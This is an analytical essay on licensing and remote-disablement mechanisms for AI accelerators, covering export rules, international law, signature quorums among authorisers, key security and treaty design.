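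The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by early December, and it wasn't one of the three chip bills that Eastland reported as cleared for the defence package. One of those three, the AI Overwatch Act, also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Nvidia warned in July that restrictions on remote access could materially affect its business. On 30 November, it said it was applying the new rule and supported legislation to give the rule a clear basis.

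### From tracking to operating licences

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, had a backdoor. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them, and the agency published no technical evidence to the contrary.

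A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post against both backdoors and kill switches, which he called "a gift to hackers". He compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US proposal for encryption hardware whose keys the government could obtain. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving the government access. Reber also rejected a comparison with remote erasing on phones, because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature and controls it.

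Clipper is an imperfect comparison because it threatened the confidentiality of people's conversations, whereas an operating licence affects whether a chip works at all. The objection still applies, because both systems create keys that would be very valuable to a thief. It applies much less to location checks, since someone who broke into the tracking service could learn where chips were but couldn't necessarily disable them. Nvidia's requirement of November 2026 is therefore compatible with the 2025 post. The company had changed its public position on tracking but had not endorsed disabling chips.

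Foster wants to go further than tracking. He told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a bill requiring licences to operate advanced chips, and that each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. The bill would come closer than any earlier American bill to the operating licences that researchers propose.

The rule's effect would depend on what "connect" means. If a chip needed a licence only to join the internet, an owner could train a model on an isolated cluster. If it needed one to exchange data with other chips, the rule could stop large training runs but leave single chips working. Foster would also have to specify how often a licence expired, since a chip checked only once could run indefinitely afterwards. He didn't say in his description whether the rule would cover chips in the United States, or how it would treat those already sold.

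### What a buyer state would give up

A country that buys American chips already depends on American companies for repairs, software and replacements. If relations worsen, it loses these gradually, and its data centres can keep working for months or years. If the chips needed operating licences to run, the country could lose most of its AI computing within days. Its hospitals and banks might then depend on decisions by a foreign official whom its courts couldn't overrule.

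Something similar has already happened with software. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it, though India had not. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft soon restored the services. The US government could affect a whole country in the same way by refusing to renew licences for accelerators, and an Indian court would have less influence over that government than over a company with offices in India.

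Remote disablement can also protect people in another country. In 2022, Russian soldiers took farm machinery from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya. The dealer's tracking system showed where the machines had gone, and someone locked them remotely before the thieves could use them. Few people would call this an attack on Russia's sovereignty, because the dealer was the rightful owner, but a data centre's owners would see it differently if they had paid for the chips being disabled.

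The November rule gives buyer states some idea of how the United States might use its influence. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them or make it harder for them to buy chips. Commerce also added licence requirements for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters can avoid these requirements if they meet reporting conditions, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia could receive chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor's. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

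The host government can sometimes provide much of what Washington wants. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Malaysian inspectors could then act under Malaysian law, and Malaysia would keep control of its own computing. This approach doesn't help if the host government itself breaks the rules.

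### Could disabling a chip abroad be unlawful?

International law forbids one state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). It held that American support for armed rebels was an unlawful intervention, but that cutting aid and imposing a trade embargo were not, although the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries.

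By that standard, refusing to renew one smuggler's licences would probably be lawful, because it wouldn't coerce the government of the country where the chips were. Turning off every accelerator in a country to make it change its foreign policy would be much closer to unlawful intervention. The United States could reply that withholding a licence is like an embargo, since it only declines to supply something. This argument is stronger for a dead man's switch than for a command sent into another country to stop a chip. But the buyer paid for a working chip and suffers the same loss either way, so a court might not give the distinction much weight.

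An act can also violate a country's sovereignty without coercing it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by a group of legal experts, concluded that a state can violate another's sovereignty by remotely disabling equipment there. Governments disagree about this, and the United Kingdom has denied that a separate rule of sovereignty applies to such operations. No international court has ruled on a remotely disabled AI chip.

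A host state could remove most of the difficulty by agreeing in advance to specified grounds for disablement, perhaps as part of a trade agreement. A contract between Nvidia and a data centre would not be enough, because a private company can't give up its government's rights. If a state broke an AI agreement, international law might also allow the injured states to respond with countermeasures, which are proportionate acts that would otherwise be unlawful. Countermeasures should be reversible where possible, which favours withholding a licence over destroying the chip.

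### Would buyers go elsewhere?

China's behaviour suggests that a rival will look for other suppliers if it merely suspects that chips contain backdoors. After questioning Nvidia about backdoors in 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. By August 2026, Nvidia described its revenue from sales to Chinese data centres as near zero. American export controls and China's wish to build up its own chip industry also contributed to the decline.

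Most countries have fewer alternatives. If a law covered all American accelerators, they could not avoid the mechanism by switching from Nvidia to AMD or Google. They could buy from Huawei, but its output is limited and it serves Chinese customers first. In the short term, many buyers would probably accept a licence requirement rather than go without advanced chips. Over ten years, the requirement would give them a stronger reason to finance other manufacturers or keep using old chips that lack the mechanism.

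The risk to the United States depends on how often it uses its power to disable chips abroad, and for what purpose. If it disabled only chips that had clearly been smuggled, most lawful buyers might tolerate this. If it threatened to withhold licences during a tariff dispute, even friendly governments would start looking for replacements. Before buying, these governments could ask for long-term licences for hospitals and other essential services, a guaranteed notice period, and shared control over renewals.

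## Choosing who can grant or refuse permission

If a buyer state shares control over renewals, its chips will run only with licences that several parties have signed. A chip can check almost any combination of signatures, so the hardware doesn't determine who should sign. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves this open, but mentions domestic regulators and members of an international agreement as possibilities. Chipmakers, courts and exporting governments are also candidates.

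| Authoriser | Whom it answers to | Who can pressure it | What happens if it goes silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Shareholders and the courts of its home country | Its home government and its largest customers | Chips stop everywhere unless someone takes over the keys |
| Domestic regulator | Ministers and legislators | The government of the day and the firms it regulates | Chips in one country stop, and courts there can demand a reply |
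| Court-supervised body | Judges who apply published standards | Legislators, who can change its mandate | A judge can order a temporary licence, if there is time |
| Exporting state | Its own voters, but not foreign owners | Its security agencies and domestic industry | Chips abroad stop, and foreign courts can't help |
| Group of states | The government of each member | Any member with a veto | It depends on how many signatures the chip needs |

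The chipmaker would be the quickest authoriser to set up because it already signs the firmware for its chips. It would also keep some power under any other authoriser, because in a design that puts the licence check in firmware, whoever signs the firmware can weaken the check or add a new condition. A chipmaker might, for commercial reasons, be slow to renew the licences of a customer designing a competing chip.

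For the domestic data centre in the earlier example, a regulator under court supervision seems the best choice. Its officials could refuse a licence within hours, and a judge could overrule them.

Choosing who grants permission is harder for chips used abroad. Aarne and Petrie describe a licence issued by the government of the country where the owner uses the chip. That country would then not depend on a foreign official for permission, but the licence would not stop a dangerous run that its own government supported.

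Protecting the exporter and the host from each other takes more than two key holders. If only those two hold keys, a chip that accepts either signature lets the host approve anything it likes, while a chip that needs both lets the exporter shut down the host's chips at will. For example, the exporter, the host and three states acceptable to both could each hold a key, with any three signatures making a valid licence. This would prevent the exporter from blocking a chip alone and the host from approving a run alone.

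### Writing rules and refusing one owner

An authoriser might be able to set a rule for every chip, such as a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP, or to refuse permission to a particular owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* treats these as separate mechanisms and argues that general rules are harder to abuse, because whoever writes them can't easily single anyone out. The power to refuse individual owners is useful when the chip can't detect the reason for a refusal, for example that the owner stole the chip or failed an audit.

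A location rule falls somewhere in between. If chips work only near a trusted landmark, the landmark's operator decides where they can work but can't discriminate between owners unless the chips identify themselves. The operator could get around this by responding only to chips that do.

General rules can also target someone. Aarne and Petrie point out that a group of states could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one rival uses. They expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules for this reason. If a new rule needs $k$ votes out of $n$, a state must hold $n-k+1$ votes to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as $n-k$, which is one too few.)

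In the basic version of one proposal, every approver must sign a new set of rules. If the approvers can't agree on a new set before the current one expires, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

The extension prevents one approver from stopping everyone else's chips by refusing to sign anything. This would matter most if that approver had secretly learned to unlock its own chips, because it could then continue computing after its rivals' chips stopped.

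But extensions create a loophole. After the approvers agree on a stricter rule, a group of them large enough to sign an extension could secretly prolong the old rule for their own data centres. The chips there would have no way to detect the stricter rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

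For refusals, the proposal is nearly the opposite. A licence from any one of several major states would be valid, so all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips could be disabled. This protects lawful owners well but makes the block much weaker. The owner of the unknown foreign site would need a licence from only one friendly government, and a thief could issue licences with only one state's key.

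### How many signatures to require

If a licence needs signatures from $k$ of $n$ authorisers, $n-k+1$ refusals block it. With five authorisers, three refusals block a licence that needs three signatures, but if all five must sign, any one of them can block it.

Silence has the same effect as refusal. If each authoriser is unreachable a fraction $q$ of the time, independently of the others, the chance that too few are available to sign is

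$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{j=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^{j} (1-q)^{n-j}$$

The table applies this to five authorisers who are each unreachable 2% of the time.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that block a licence | Keys a thief needs | Chance that too few can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.0000003% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.00008% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.008% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 9.6% |

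Requiring all five authorisers to sign gives the best protection against stolen keys, but almost one request in ten fails. Requiring only three signatures makes failures over a thousand times rarer, and a thief still needs three keys. It also takes three dishonest authorisers either to approve a dangerous run or to block a harmless one. Three of five is therefore a sensible starting point if approving a dangerous run and blocking a harmless one are about equally bad.

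A failed request doesn't immediately stop a chip, because the owner can try again before the current licence expires. If each authoriser's 2% downtime consists of brief interruptions, most owners would never notice it. But each authoriser could instead have one outage a year, lasting about a week. If all five had to sign, and owners renewed one-week licences halfway through, the chips could then stop five times a year, for up to almost four days each time.

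The figures in the table also assume that authorisers fail independently, which is least likely in a crisis. Authorisers may rely on the same undersea cables or buy their secure hardware from the same company. If a shared problem made three of the five unreachable 0.5% of the time, a three-of-five system would fail at least that often, over 60 times the rate in the table. A flaw in shared equipment could also let a thief take several keys at once. Political decisions are even less independent, since a crisis that leads one state to refuse a licence may lead its allies to refuse too.

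The internet's address system had this kind of problem in 2020. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the system's master signing key in secure hardware. Volunteers from several countries hold physical keys needed to access it, and some of them normally travel to each signing ceremony. The pandemic stopped many from travelling at the same time. Some posted their safe-deposit box keys to ICANN's staff, and the April ceremony produced enough signatures to last nine months instead of the usual three.

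ICANN kept the internet's address system working only by temporarily giving up some of the separation between key holders and signing further in advance. In an emergency, the authorisers of AI chips might also have to give up some separation and issue longer licences, at a time when long licences could be most dangerous.

### Stolen and destroyed keys

A thief with enough licensing keys can approve any computation but can't stop anyone else's chips. Destroying enough of the keys stops every chip, though it doesn't let the attacker approve anything. The keys for changing the rules are more dangerous because a thief could use them to remove the limits on some chips and block others, so a rule change should require more signatures than an ordinary licence.

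*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key. It also recommends encrypted backups in several places. Backups make it harder to destroy a key, but each one gives thieves another target.

The paper also proposes using different keys for different batches of chips. If a manufacturer divided a million chips into 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 chips, enough for the cluster in the example. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by scattering each batch among many customers. An owner of 10,000 chips would then have only about 100 from each batch, and would need most of the keys to unlock the cluster. This helps only if the authoriser stores the keys separately, since otherwise a thief could take them all at once.

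A stolen key may be impossible to replace, because the main design in the paper builds the public key permanently into the chip so that nobody can substitute another. If the chip contained five public keys and required three signatures, each theft would permanently weaken the chip's protection, and the third would defeat it, even if the thefts were years apart.

Threshold signatures could solve much of this problem. The authorisers hold shares of one private key and use them together to produce a single signature. They can replace their shares regularly without changing the public key in the chip, which makes stolen shares useless unless the thief collects enough of them between one replacement and the next.

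### What the Clipper chip shows

The Clipper chip of 1993, which Nvidia's security chief compared to kill switches, also used divided keys. Each chip encrypted telephone calls with its own key, and the US government split that key between two agencies. Police with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen to a call.

This was formally a two-of-two quorum, but both agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an agency within the Treasury, answered to the president. Five keys held by five departments of one government would have the same weakness.

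Clipper's designers also kept its encryption method secret, which limited outside scrutiny. Each call carried a block of data that police needed to recover the key, and the receiving chip tested this data with a 16-bit checksum. A random fake therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Matt Blaze exploited this with an attack that found a working fake in about 42 minutes on average. An open design might have exposed the weakness before anyone built the chip. Few people outside government bought Clipper phones, and the government soon gave up on the plan.

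The power to refuse a licence is harder for a government to abuse unnoticed than the access to secrets that Clipper gave it. An owner who doesn't get a licence knows straight away and can complain, whereas someone whose calls the police record may never find out. But a failure of the licensing system would do much more damage than a failure of Clipper. If someone had destroyed all of Clipper's keys, the phones would still have worked.

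### Preventing abuse

**Mass disablement in wartime** would be the most damaging abuse. A state that controlled renewals could shut down an enemy's chips, or threaten to do the same to an ally that refused to join the war. A quorum that included neutral states would make this harder, and long licences would give victims time to respond.

Hospitals and other essential users need stronger protection, but a chip can't detect that it is in a hospital. An authority could instead register a hospital's chips and exempt up to a fixed number of them. Exempting 100 chips would barely weaken a limit on large training runs, since 100 chips would take almost eight years to complete the run in the example. The authority would need checks to stop hospitals from renting out their chips or pooling them.

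Irrevocably approving some workloads would also help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests doing this for common scientific simulations and for AI models that testers have found safe. It warns that people may not discover how a model can be misused until long after approving it. A state that could approve its own programs might also use this power to get around an international limit.

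A government could also use its licensing power **against rivals or critics** in subtler ways, such as delaying licences for a company that supported the opposition and citing security as the reason. Written standards, stated reasons and a quick appeal would help prevent this, as would a public log of licensing decisions if it recorded unanswered requests as well as refusals.

Compensation would also give officials a reason to be careful. If each chip in the example cluster rents for $2 an hour, a wrongful refusal would cost the owner $480,000 a day. The authority should pay the compensation from its own budget, because otherwise the officials who made the mistake might hardly notice the cost.

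**Gradual widening of the rules** is hard to prevent because each step may seem reasonable. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an authority refuse to renew a chip's permission if the chip had moved to a prohibited country, its owner had links to a banned organisation, or new export controls covered it. The last condition would let a government withdraw permission for chips whose sale it had already approved.

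Aarne and Petrie recommend limiting any international agreement to genuine threats to international security, and writing this limit into national laws or even constitutions. They would also keep the mechanism out of personal devices. Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Its simplest form lets owners decline any update. But the authority would have to start with very strict rules, and couldn't make owners install a fix for a security flaw.

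A law could instead make the power expire after, say, five years unless the legislature renewed it. The mechanism would still be in the chips, so a later government could revive the power by passing another law. Manufacturers could prevent this by designing chips to run without licences after a certain date, but a dangerous owner could then wait until that date.

### Joining and leaving an agreement

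The main treaty proposals differ most in what would happen to a country's chips if it left.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A new International AI Agency would set safety standards, and members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that didn't meet them. Countries that later complied could buy chips again.

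The agreement could begin with very few members, because the supply chain depends on companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Other countries would join to keep their access to chips. Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China. He also accepts that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that allowed only some countries to have advanced chips.

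Belfield's proposed agreement mostly covers future chip sales, but he would also consider chips that need continuing approval, or approval from several parties before a large training run. He compares this second arrangement to "distributing a veto". His outline sets no terms for withdrawal. A country that left would lose access to new chips, but its existing chips would keep working unless they needed approval and the remaining members withheld it.

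Al Ramiah and colleagues want their "pause button" to apply worldwide. Their models are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which each have more than 190 members. Either a national regulator or a treaty body would issue the operating licences. The choice matters because a national regulator would leave each government free to license its own dangerous runs.

Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawal whose legal status is still disputed. The treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its interests. North Korea had given notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect, so in 2003 it claimed it had to wait only one more day. Under a similar clause, a country that gave the full three months' notice could still complete three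 29-day training runs on 10,000 chips before it left. A treaty body would therefore have to issue short licences and keep enforcing the limit throughout the notice period.

After that, the treaty body could refuse all further licences. This would discourage members from leaving, but it would also discourage countries from joining, since they would risk losing even the computing their hospitals use. It would be better to let a departing country's chips keep running small jobs.

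In the flexHEG proposal, a few major states or blocs would approve the rules, and smaller states could share one seat. If a state left, its existing chips would still be bound by the rules, because it couldn't change those rules alone. It would have to make or buy new chips without the mechanism, which would give the others time to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members could spread chip production among themselves so that no bloc could make chips alone.

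However, a departing approver would still have its key. If every change to the rules needed every approver's signature, the others couldn't remove the departing state without its consent. They could only keep extending the old rules. The treaty could let a supermajority replace an approver, but the supermajority could also use that power to expel a state that merely disagreed.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine whether states would stay in such an agreement. Cooperation has a value of 1 for each of two sides, while losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0. If $W$ is the value of winning, $p$ is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and $d$ is the chance that the first side to defect wins if there is no catastrophe, neither side gains by defecting when

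$$W(1-p)\,d < 1$$

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as $d$ is below about 74%. If winning is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to 56%. Nobody knows the true values, so the model is more useful for comparing types of agreement than for predicting whether one would last.

Aarne and Petrie favour verification over shared blocks. If one side breaks an agreement based on verification, the other can respond at once by using its own chips without restriction. Under a shared block, a state that had secretly learned to unlock its chips could gain a lead while everyone else's chips were still restricted, and it could refuse to sign any change that would release those chips. They think a shared block would be more stable only if a few hours of cheating could give one side a decisive advantage, which they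 considered implausible in April 2025.

States that chose a shared block anyway would need a way to release their own chips quickly after a proven violation, perhaps with fewer signatures than an ordinary rule change requires. They would also have to agree on what counted as proof, because a false accusation could otherwise end the limit for everyone.
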